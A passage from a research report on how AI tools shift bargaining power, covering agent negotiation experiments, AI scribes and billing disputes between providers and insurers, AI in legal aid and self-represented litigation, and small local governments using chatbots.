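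The agents also closed deals without human approval. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that research on autonomous negotiation tends to leave out how much control users keep. A hospital administrator who approved each offer would catch some mistakes but might also settle too early. The results could also differ if one side used an agent and the other a human negotiator. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether bargaining between agents resembles bargaining with people.

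Both agents could also use the marketplace freely, but an insurer could block a hospital's agent from its website. Pattison and colleagues describe an emerging standard under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's, and they see a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity as part of it.

### Whether good enough is enough

A weak agent can lose money by making mistakes, such as accepting a price below cost, or by conceding too much. As cheap models improve, their mistakes should become rare, so a more expensive model would prevent few additional ones. The gap between two models may therefore stop mattering for work such as checking that a payment matches a contract.

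Liang and Xu compared older "baseline" models with newer mid-tier and flagship ones, each bargaining with a copy of itself. At least one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models, 0.6% between mid-tier models, and none between flagships. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that do not work through a problem before answering. The mid-tier models included GPT-5-mini, so an institution did not need the most expensive model to avoid these losses. A simple automatic check that each deal was profitable would also have prevented most of them.

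Avoiding mistakes did not get weaker models an equal share. GPT-5-mini rarely accepted a loss-making contract but still got a smaller share than GPT-5.2. Haiku closed many deals that people considered fair, but at worse prices than Opus. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested leading proprietary and open-weight models on more than 110 negotiation tasks and also found substantial gaps in performance.

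Using more reasoning with the same model may make less difference. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 reached deals faster with more reasoning, but the split did not change significantly. However, both sides' agents appear to have used the same amount of reasoning, so the test would not detect an advantage for a side that used more than its opponent.

Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that losses shrink as the weaker model improves. Sellers using GPT-3.5 against DeepSeek-R1 received 14.1% less money than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1. With the better Qwen2.5-14B, sellers received only about 7% less. For buyers, the same change reduced the overpayment from about 2% to 1.1%. But replacing GPT-3.5 with a better model both raised the weaker side's ability and narrowed the gap with its opponent. To find out whether a good enough model avoids these losses even against a stronger one, an experiment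 would have to improve both models while keeping the gap between them the same. Such a test would now be possible, because developers have released stronger models, both cheap and expensive, since Project Deal.

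## Billing and claims data: hospitals, practices and insurers

American healthcare providers and insurers already use AI on the same medical claims. In studies of large hospital systems, doctors with AI scribes billed more. Insurers have begun to respond by paying less. Lower payments could also reduce the income of small practices that never had an AI scribe, but nobody appears to have measured this yet.

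### From a visit to a payment

After an office visit, the doctor writes a note about the patient's problems and treatment, and the doctor or a specialist coder translates the note into billing codes. Visits by established patients have five levels, numbered 99211 to 99215. The level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. The practice sends the codes to the insurer on a claim, and the insurer's software checks the claim against the patient's coverage and the insurer's payment rules.

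The insurer can then pay the claim, ask for the medical record, deny payment or downcode the visit, which means paying for a lower level of service than the practice billed. The practice has to accept the result or appeal. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* says downcoding costs a practice about $50 per visit on average. (Advisory Board belongs to Optum, part of the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare.) HFMA's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026), from an association of health care finance staff, cites an estimate that an appeal cost $57.23 in 2023. At those averages, appealing a downcoded visit loses money even if the practice wins.

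Insurers usually pay a hospital one sum per stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. A secondary diagnosis such as anemia can move the stay into a higher-paid tier, because patients with complications tend to need more care. The hospital gets the higher payment whether or not this patient needed more care.

AI scribes can raise coding intensity by recording details that a hurried doctor would leave out, and AI coding software can raise it further by searching the record for more diagnoses to bill. The insurer pays more whether the higher code is more accurate or overstates how sick the patient is.

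### Approval before treatment

Some treatments need prior authorization. The practice has to find out whether the insurer requires approval, collect the relevant records and submit a request. The insurer compares the request with its own medical criteria, then approves it, denies it or asks for more information.

According to *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), four major insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. Most requests still involve phone calls or faxes. Each round costs the provider an estimated $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. A two-doctor practice must track the same differences between insurers as a large health system, with far fewer staff.

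Providers use AI to fill in approval requests, draft the medical justification and write appeals. Insurers use it to sort requests by complexity and to help reviewers decide. Some newer systems try to resolve requests during the visit. For example, if a doctor requests 18 physical therapy sessions and the guideline supports 12, the software can offer immediate approval for 12 and list what the insurer would need for the rest. Optum reported that a pilot of its system with Cleveland Clinic reduced appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%. Those are the company's own figures, from a very large hospital system.

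In private Medicare plans, patients and providers appeal only 12% of prior authorization denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. Appeals therefore overturn about 10% of all denials, and the other 90% stand. Many of those may be correct, but a tool that makes appeals easier could still get many others overturned.

### What scribes bring in

The $3,044 revenue gain in the break-even calculation comes from a study by Holmgren and colleagues of 1,565 physicians and about 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. During that time, 698 of the physicians began using a scribe. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among physicians who had not adopted one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between physicians and trends that affect everyone.

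Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week. Medicare uses these units to price medical services and paid about $32 for each in 2025, so the increase comes to $3,044 a year, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly $1,450 to $4,600. The share of claims that insurers denied did not change.

UCSF puts the increase at 5.8%, with 2.8% more visits, so about half of the gain came from the additional visits and the rest from higher billing per visit. The study could not determine whether the higher billing per visit reflected extra services, more accurate codes or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified).

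Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues found a smaller gain in a larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centers, of whom 1,809 got access to an AI scribe. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%, and spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Each adopter's visits brought in an extra $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. UCSF was one of the five centers, so the two results are not fully independent.

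In both studies, most adopters chose to use a scribe. Doctors who were about to expand their practice anyway may have been quicker to sign up, which would exaggerate the gain.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, 2026) studied a six-hospital academic network that gave physicians access at different times, without telling them the exact date in advance, which reduces the problem of self-selection. Their estimate is much higher, at about 20% more work per physician each month. Physicians had five or six more visits a month and about three more at the two highest levels.

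Aslim and colleagues argue that the shift to higher levels reflects care doctors actually delivered, because the scribe records each visit more completely. But more complete notes are one of the main reasons coding intensity rises. Even if every code is accurate, the insurer pays more for the same visit.

Vendors advertise larger gains than the two UCSF-linked studies found. PHTI cites a report on the scribe company Suki in which a hospital system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF estimate. Another vendor advertises $13,000 per clinician per year. A small practice that budgets on these figures could gain much less than it expects.

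The research has two gaps that matter for small institutions. First, all three studies took place in academic systems, so the gain at a two-doctor clinic is unknown. Second, Holmgren and Rotenstein calculated their dollar estimates by multiplying what doctors billed by Medicare's rates, so the estimates would include the full amount for any visit that a private insurer downcoded. Both studies ended before October 2025, when the insurer Cigna introduced a prominent downcoding policy.

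### Whether the extra billing reflects sicker patients

Insurers complain that providers' AI raises medical costs, and most of the evidence comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents insurers. BCBSA estimated in March 2026 that more aggressive, AI-enabled coding might account for about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide. In September, LaPointe reported a newer BCBSA estimate of $942 million over two years.

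Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. They used hospital claims from Blue Cross plans with about 62 million members. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute a fifth of that rise to coding intensity.

The increase was concentrated in a tenth of the hospitals. In that group, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025. At the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. The researchers chose the first group because its coding had grown fastest, so some difference between the groups was inevitable. The first group also started lower, so part of its rise could be catching up, although it ended 4.4 percentage points above the others.

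Maternity data allow a more specific test. At hospitals where diagnoses of anemia after delivery grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. The share of patients who got a blood transfusion, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One Blue Cross plan then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for anemia.

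The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (AHA, 2026) that hospitals treat sicker patients than they used to. It says the population is older, simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and coding guidelines have changed. The association also accuses insurers of exaggerating their own members' illnesses when Medicare pays them more for sicker members. A hospital billing executive quoted in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) adds that anemia can count as a diagnosis if it requires monitoring or further tests, even without a transfusion.

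That is a fair objection to the transfusion comparison, but it does not explain the audit's findings. An aging population is also unlikely to explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others. However, the audit covered a single extreme case, and an insurer carried it out.

The evidence linking AI to rising codes is weaker than the evidence that codes are rising. Wennberg and colleagues infer the link from timing and vendors' announcements. According to BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the association reviewed hospitals that had disclosed using AI or whose vendors had disclosed it. But a hospital can also raise its coding by training staff to look for particular diagnoses.

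Outpatient data have the same problem. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the health data company Trilliant Health, examined six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, and high-level visits also became more common in physician offices nationally. New rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose a billing level, and scribes became common only near the end of the period.

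The Blue Cross hospital comparison included only hospitals with at least 500 admissions of the plans' patients over three years. Many of the smallest hospitals would not qualify, so there is little evidence on whether they shared in any gain.

### How cuts could reach practices without AI

PHTI's report describes how a small practice could lose money because other providers use AI. Large systems adopt AI scribes and bill more, insurers respond by paying less, and some of the cuts also apply to practices whose billing never rose.

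Suppose an insurer cuts all its rates by 2%. A practice that gained 5.8% in revenue from an AI scribe is still up 3.7% (1.058 × 0.98 = 1.037), while a practice without a scribe is down 2%. At UCSF's level of billing, the practice with the scribe gains about $1,900 a year per physician, before paying for the scribe, and the other loses about $1,050.

The loss would grow as scribes spread. In the table, the insurer cuts its rates just enough to keep its total spending the same despite the extra billing.

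| Adopters' share of original billing | Rate cut | Adopter's revenue | Non-adopter's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.0% | +3.7% | −2.0% |
| 70% | 3.9% | +1.7% | −3.9% |
| 90% | 5.0% | +0.6% | −5.0% |

Early adopters of AI scribes gain the most. By the time adopters account for 90% of billing, a practice with a scribe brings in barely more revenue than before, while a practice without one has lost 5% of its revenue. Insurers' actual cuts might be about half as large, because half of the UCSF gain came from extra visits, and insurers have less reason to recover that money.

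Dai, Kvedar and Polsky make the same argument in their *Policy brief*. They warn that late adopters may miss the temporary gain and then work under lower rates that insurers set in response to everyone else's gains.

How much non-adopters lose depends on the kind of cut. A lower base rate affects everyone, though a large system may be able to refuse it when its contract is up for renewal, and small practices have less power to do so. But many of the insurer programs PHTI lists target outliers, such as doctors who bill more high-level visits than their peers. Those programs should affect heavy users of scribes first, and might spare a practice whose billing has not changed.

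According to the *Policy brief*, Cigna pays for many visits at the top two billing levels as if they were one level lower, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. A scribe produces that kind of documentation. A doctor who treats very sick patients and writes short notes by hand could lose money on visits that deserved the higher payment.

PHTI describes all this as a risk and says the effect of insurers' cuts is "not yet known." It drew on a January 2026 workshop with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology developers, investors and federal agencies, whose comments were not for attribution. It bases its statement that non-adopters are more often small, rural and independent on federal data about predictive AI in hospitals. AI scribes have spread more widely than predictive AI, and some are free, so fewer providers may be exposed than those data suggest.

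Researchers could measure the effect by comparing what practices without scribes receive per visit before and after an insurer introduces downcoding, using insurers without such a policy as a control. The Cigna policy has a clear starting date, and several other insurers paused or withdrew theirs after doctors and state regulators objected, so there should be enough variation to study.

### Whether insurers target providers that rarely appeal

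An insurer that could predict who will appeal would have a reason to underpay everyone else. MedCity News' *When AI Becomes a Payer Advantage, Hospitals Cannot Afford to Stay Reactive* states that insurers already do this. Its author, Paul Havey, is an executive at Revecore, a company that helps hospitals manage their billing and benefits if they worry about this. Havey describes "denial risk scores" that include the chance of an appeal, but he gives no data and names no insurer that uses them.

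Other reports fit this account without confirming it. HFMA quotes a finance director at Nebraska Medicine who says insurers used to review mainly claims of around $100,000 and now review much smaller ones. Hospitals are least likely to appeal small claims. But AI also makes each review cheaper, so an insurer would extend its reviews to smaller claims even if it knew nothing about who appeals.

Insurers currently have only a modest reason to predict who will appeal a denial. If about 90% of prior authorization denials already stand, an insurer can expect to keep most of its denials without such predictions. They would become more valuable if AI made appeals common at most hospitals but a few still rarely appealed.

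Havey also says that denial rates can stay flat while underpayments grow, so total denial rates cannot show whether insurers target providers that seldom appeal. A better test would compare similar claims sent to the same insurer by providers with high and low appeal rates. If the insurer denies or downcodes claims from the low-appeal providers more often, and stops doing so when they start appealing, that would be strong evidence of targeting. Insurers and some large billing companies have the data for this test.

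### What AI appeals have achieved

Large health systems report some success using AI to write appeal letters. According to HFMA, Nebraska Medicine cut the time to write a letter from 15 minutes to 8–10 minutes. Its success rate on appeals rose from 68–70% to about 71–72%, although it used AI for only some of them. Kaiser Permanente, a much larger system, says AI letters increased its recovery rate by about 15%. Both systems reported their own figures without comparison groups, so other changes may have contributed.

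There are no comparable results for small practices or small hospitals. If they leave more denials unanswered than large systems do, they could gain more. Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 denials a year, appeals 400 and wins 280. If better appeal letters raise its success rate from 70% to 72%, it wins eight more. If cheaper letters let it file 400 more appeals, it wins 160 more even if only 40% of the new ones succeed.

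Some of this requires no special software. Staff at UMC Health System in Texas used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, to compare an insurer's stated reason for a denial with the insurer's current manual, and found that the insurer had cited the previous year's policy. A small hospital could make the same check if someone had time to start it.

Losses that never appear as denials are harder to recover. A Kaiser finance executive told HFMA that insurers often pay for a cheaper diagnosis group or at a lower emergency rate without labeling the payment as a reduction. Kaiser finds these cases with software that compares paid claims with its negotiated rates. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, warns that practices that don't check for this risk losing significant revenue as more insurers downcode automatically. A tool that drafts appeals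 would not help a practice that has neither the software nor a billing specialist, because nobody there would know there was anything to appeal.

### Who pays for the contest

Hospitals and insurers both expect AI to save them money. Roy and S K reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the hospital chain HCA expected AI to save it about $400 million that year, and UnitedHealth nearly $1 billion. HCA's finance chief had described its AI as a response to growing denials and underpayments. But these forecasts cover all kinds of work, including clinical paperwork, so they don't show how much either side expects to gain at the other's expense.

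AI can make each round of paperwork cheaper and still raise the total cost if it leads to more rounds. Using the midpoints of PHTI's estimates, one round of prior authorization costs the provider and insurer about $70 combined. If AI halves that cost but each request goes through three rounds instead of one, the total rises to $105. Workshop participants described such exchanges as "bot wars". PHTI has so far found no evidence that AI has lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included.

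This resembles the contest model, in which both sides spend more and neither gains an advantage. However, an insurer can pass much of its cost on to employers and patients through next year's premiums, while a small practice is usually tied to the rates in its contract and has to absorb the cost. If insurers eventually cancel out the extra revenue from scribes, practices will have to keep paying for the scribes to avoid falling behind. The scribes would still save doctors time on notes, which many value for its own sake.

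Polsky, a health economist who co-wrote the *Policy brief*, told reporters that the winners would be the most sophisticated providers. Advisory Board quotes him as saying that the adopters are "the haves, not the have-nots." His forecast agrees with what is known about who adopts first, but it has not yet shown up in data on practices' incomes.

### Payment rules that would change the result

The effect on practices without AI depends largely on how precisely insurers target their price cuts. One option in PHTI's report is to lower prices for high-level visits only at practices where coding intensity has suddenly risen, so practices that had not changed their billing would keep their rates. A longer-term option is to reset the price of each service to reflect the work that AI saves. That would be simpler and harder to dispute, but it would reduce payments to doctors who still write every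 note by hand.

Dai and colleagues recommend that regulators make the criteria for downcoding public and give providers a way to appeal. They also suggest random audits that compare a visit's recording with the signed note, which could separate accurate coding from exaggeration. But the recording could be gone before an audit takes place. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the scribe company kept recordings for only 30 days, and an insurer may not question a claim until much later.

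A federal rule gives many public and private plans until January 1, 2027 to let providers' software look up prior authorization requirements and receive decisions electronically. This could help small practices more than large ones, because large systems already have staff who know each insurer's rules. But the practice's record software has to support the connection, and the rule doesn't require insurers to use the same medical criteria. Workshop participants also suggested letting providers skip prior authorization if they accept a lower price. A practice with no one to handle the requests might agree, but it would then be paid less because it lacks staff.

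Stricter rules on coding could also lead hospitals to raise revenue in other ways, such as choosing easier patients. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, simulated hospitals that could do this as well as upcode. When auditing prevented upcoding, the selection of easy patients more than doubled. The researchers then used a language model to search for better rules, and found a set that eliminated upcoding and halved the number of patients that hospitals rejected. Real hospitals may behave quite differently. But if large hospitals started avoiding difficult patients, some of those patients would probably end up at small hospitals that have no practical way to turn them away.

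## Court records and legal-aid trials: small firms and people without lawyers

Better arguments should help a small party more before a neutral judge than before an insurer. In controlled trials, AI has made legal work faster and often better. Since chatbots spread, far more Americans have sued in federal court without a lawyer, though they rarely win a judgment. There is much less evidence that AI helps defendants, who are the weaker side in most debt and eviction cases.

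### Where small legal actors meet large ones

A solo lawyer who sues a big company usually faces a big law firm. The mismatch is often greatest in discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to give the other its relevant documents. A large firm can assign a team to read them, while a solo lawyer may have to read thousands of pages alone. Software that searches and summarizes documents should help the solo lawyer a good deal, as long as it doesn't miss a key document.

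The landlords and debt collectors that legal aid offices face are repeat players in Galanter's sense, and many of the people they sue have no lawyer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that American state courts have 15 million civil cases a year, and that about three-quarters involve someone who cannot afford a lawyer. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. When a defendant doesn't respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment, which may let it take money from the defendant's wages.

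The court is supposed to check the collector's paperwork before granting a default judgment. In Los Angeles, its research attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments won by debt buyers, which are companies that buy unpaid debts. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The court should have reduced the amount in 10% of the cases, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment. A defendant's lawyer would have had good reason to look for these errors, and a chatbot might have found some of them.

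### Trials with law students and legal aid staff

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI tools from 2024 on realistic legal work. The tools were OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. Each of 127 law students did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included writing to a client, analyzing a complaint and drafting a contract.

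Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). They also cut the time needed for five of the tasks by 12% to 37%. Quality improved mainly in litigation work. Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025) reports that neither tool produced a better contract. The results are therefore more encouraging for a legal aid lawyer fighting an eviction than for a town attorney negotiating with a vendor, though newer models may well be better at contracts.

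AI seems to improve less skilled people's work the most. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly, with the largest improvements among the lowest-skilled. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a 2026 trial with about 100 students. Those who used AI to pull together legal sources did 50% to 70% better on that task than those who didn't, and finished sooner. They also did better on the next task, which everyone did without AI. When everyone used AI to revise a memo at the end, weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

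This supports the idea that AI narrows gaps in skill. But a legal aid lawyer may be as skilled as the landlord's lawyer and still have far less time for each case, so the gain in speed probably matters more to them.

Access to AI may do little without training. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. Without training, students who could use a language model did no better than those who couldn't, and only 26% of those with access used it. About ten minutes of training raised use to 41%, and the trained students scored about a third of a letter grade higher than untrained students with access.

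Chien and Kim's legal-aid field study, *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), gave 91 people paid AI tools for up to two months. Participants used the tools mostly for lower-risk work, such as summarizing documents, writing first drafts and putting legal language into plain English. A randomly chosen group also got office hours, individual help and examples from colleagues, and had significantly better results on a range of measures. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, 90% of participants said they had become more productive, but only a quarter called the increase medium to high. Participants judged their own productivity and all had AI, so the study cannot establish how much time the tools saved.

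People may need support beyond the first few weeks to keep using an AI tool. Digital Government Hub describes a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for public benefits caseworkers, whose work overlaps with legal aid. The chatbot made caseworkers' answers 40% more accurate on average and helped most with the hardest cases, but they tended to use it less over time without continued support.

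Legal aid offices seem willing to use AI. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that 74% of them used it, compared with 37% of the wider profession. The sample was only 112 people, according to *88% of Legal Aid Professionals See AI as Key for Access* by Everlaw, which sells software to lawyers. The 37% comes from a separate survey that covered only generative AI. In the 8am survey later that year, 69% of legal professionals used generative AI, so legal aid may be level with the profession rather than far ahead of it.

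No one in these trials faced an opponent who also had AI, and the tasks were much smaller than a whole lawsuit. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, cite an October 2026 evaluation in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the complex legal tasks it was given. (All three work for micro1, which publishes legal AI benchmarks, but another company ran this evaluation.) A solo lawyer can give parts of a case to AI but still has to check the work, and a large firm has more people to do that.

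### More people suing without a lawyer

From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the share was 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which both sides had lawyers did not decline, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not have hired a lawyer otherwise.

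AI very likely contributed to this. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably has too few from people without lawyers.

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has proved that AI caused the surge in filings by people without lawyers. Consumer debt and defaults have risen too, and Tashea notes that these filings also increased around the Great Recession. But that increase was about 13% over six years, while Zhang and colleagues found that such cases grew by 86% between 2022 and 2025.

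Zhang and colleagues also compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more outside prison, or 5.7 points more after they allowed for an earlier trend. Prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots, but they are also less exposed to a bad economy, so this comparison doesn't rule out Tashea's explanation. Differences between types of case are better evidence against it. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights suits, where the plaintiff has to write a long complaint, but barely changed in intellectual property suits. Small claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, did not rise, although a bad economy would probably have increased those too.

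### What happens to their cases

Plaintiffs without lawyers have not become more likely to win since chatbots spread. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days and found that these plaintiffs won a judgment in fewer than 1% of them, both before and after. Judges dismissed about 60% of the cases before and 63% after, while the share that settled rose from roughly 20% to 23%.

Settlements have more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900, because there are so many more cases. Some plaintiffs who settled probably got money they would never have asked for without AI. Others may have accepted a token payment from a defendant who wanted to avoid legal fees. The settlement amounts would help distinguish these cases.

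*The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that appeared to be AI-written and 53.6% of the others, even though the first group cited more law. The study flagged about 14% of complaints written without a court form, after subtracting the share that would have looked AI-written anyway. If judges dismiss 14% of cases 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, which is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed. The method is also more likely to miss people who carefully rewrite a chatbot's text, and they may do better than those who paste it in unchanged.

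About 79% of the people who filed the flagged complaints appeared to be first-time filers, compared with 70% for the other complaints. But they were not clearly poorer. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who got a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after chatbots spread, so the surge does not seem to come mainly from the people legal aid is meant to serve.

By spring 2025, cases involving someone without a lawyer had 38% more filings and orders in their first 180 days than before, and other cases had 23% more. This looks like a contest in which both sides put in more effort and neither gains. Colbert (2026), who worked at a defense firm in Minneapolis, recalls in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* that complaints became longer and looked more professional while "remaining legally unsound." A small town or clinic sued in such a case may have to pay a lawyer to answer every motion.

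AI can also invent court cases and other facts, errors known as hallucinations. LawSites reports that in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI, over roughly 250 assignments for each tool. Needham writes that the rate with Vincent AI was about the same as without AI. A specialist tool may therefore be safer than the general chatbot that someone without a lawyer is likely to use.

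Large firms make such mistakes too. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes a 2026 case in which Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, misled the High Court with AI search results and then reported itself to its regulator. A British immigration tribunal has also warned lawyers that it is likely to refer those who fail to supervise AI work to their regulators. People without lawyers have nobody to check their citations, though they don't risk losing a license.

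### A cheaper way to collect a debt

In May 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales announced that it had authorized Garfield AI, the first purely AI-based law firm it had approved, according to *Authorising the Algorithm* (San Miguel, 2025). Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. At launch, it charged £2 for a first polite reminder letter, Law Gazette reports.

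A little over a year later, Garfield had its first win at trial. A hospitality business owed £7,000 to Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that Taquidir used Garfield to write the claim, respond to a counterclaim, draft four witness statements and prepare the papers for trial. A junior barrister then argued the case at a three-hour hearing. The judge awarded the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Taquidir paid Garfield about £400, according to NDTV.

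The other side also had a barrister, so the case was a real contest, although the winning barrister said that courtroom advocacy remained essential. Garfield says its users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000, or about £830 per claim. It's hard to tell how much of that money the service added without knowing what share of claims succeeded or how similar creditors did without Garfield. But it probably made some claims worth pursuing that otherwise wouldn't have been, as the theory of cheap appeals predicts.

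### Who gains when filing gets cheaper

The same kind of software could help a company with 50,000 unpaid accounts. Worledge and colleagues suggest that debt buyers may file more cases as they adopt AI, but this is a forecast. They cite Shah and Levy, whose data cover federal courts, while most debt collection takes place in state courts. Collection cases in California were also rising before AI could have had much effect, so further growth alone would not show that AI was the cause.

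To see what cheaper filing could do, suppose a debt collector spends $200 to file each case, recovers an average of $300 from each default judgment, and drops any case the defendant answers. If 6% of defendants answer, the collector makes an average of $82 per case. Suing stays profitable until a third of defendants answer.

If AI cuts the cost of filing to $150, half of the defendants would have to answer before the collector lost money. Smaller debts also become worth suing over, because at a 6% response rate the average recovery needed to cover the cost falls from $213 to $160. A chatbot that helps defendants answer reduces the collector's profits, but it has to reach a great many people to outweigh the savings on filing.

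AI may help the weaker side answer lawsuits it would once have lost by default, or help the stronger side file more of them. Federal data offer little support for the first possibility. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year before chatbots spread to 3,896 in 2025. But these cases are few and unusual, and the large numbers of defaults are in state courts.

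Default rates in debt collection cases would be the most useful evidence, but only alongside the number of cases. Suppose a court receives 10,000 collection cases and 6% of defendants answer, leaving 9,400 to lose by default. If filings double to 20,000 and the response rate doubles to 12%, 17,600 people lose by default. Collectors would then win far more judgments even though a larger share of defendants responded.

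Another measure is the settlement as a share of what the collector demands, which should fall if AI strengthens defendants. Win rates in contested cases are easier to misread. People who used to default may have weaker defenses than those who always answered, so collectors could win a larger share of contested cases even while AI was helping defendants. A better measure is the share of all filed cases, including defaults, that end in a judgment for the collector.

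Bernal and Caspi are recording several of these outcomes in a randomized trial with tenants in Los Angeles (*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, 2026). They count how many tenants file an answer, lose by default, get a lawyer or have their case dismissed, and how many eviction orders the court issues. A trial of AI that drafts tenants' answers could use the same measures. In Britain, the Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomized trial of a housing-advice chatbot that can draft letters to landlords and councils.

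Such trials need to follow cases to the end, because filing more court answers doesn't always lead to better outcomes. In Arizona, researchers gave tenants a website that explained possible defenses and filled in their answers automatically. The website harmed tenants, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025).

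AI could also help the court protect defendants who never respond. Worledge and colleagues built a tool that checks a debt buyer's files against the legal requirements and highlights the relevant passages for a human reviewer. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The students had more time per case than the court's staff do, so the effect in a busy courthouse could be quite different. Stanford University (2026) says its researchers are now piloting the tool.

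## Case reports: small local governments, vendors, developers and residents

A small town buys software, rules on developers' applications, negotiates tax terms, answers public records requests and competes for grants, sometimes with only one or two employees. The evidence on how AI affects these dealings comes mostly from news reports about particular places. In most of these cases, an older imbalance in money, staff or information explains the outcome better than AI does. The clearest effect of AI so far is that residents and companies can send a town office much more paperwork than before.

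### An ordinance from a chatbot

Kingsland, Georgia, has about 20,000 residents. Its city manager, Lee Spell, often does work that would otherwise go to a staff lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on all 1,974 sessions from Spell's free ChatGPT account, which span almost three years. In December 2025, Spell had heard talk of a data center, and the city had no building standards for one. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, and it produced a draft in under a minute.

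Kingsland's council adopted the ordinance in March 2026. It limited major data centers to industrial land, usually at least 500 feet from residential zones, and required cooling systems that reuse their water, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). A town without a planning lawyer might otherwise have had no such rules when a developer applied.

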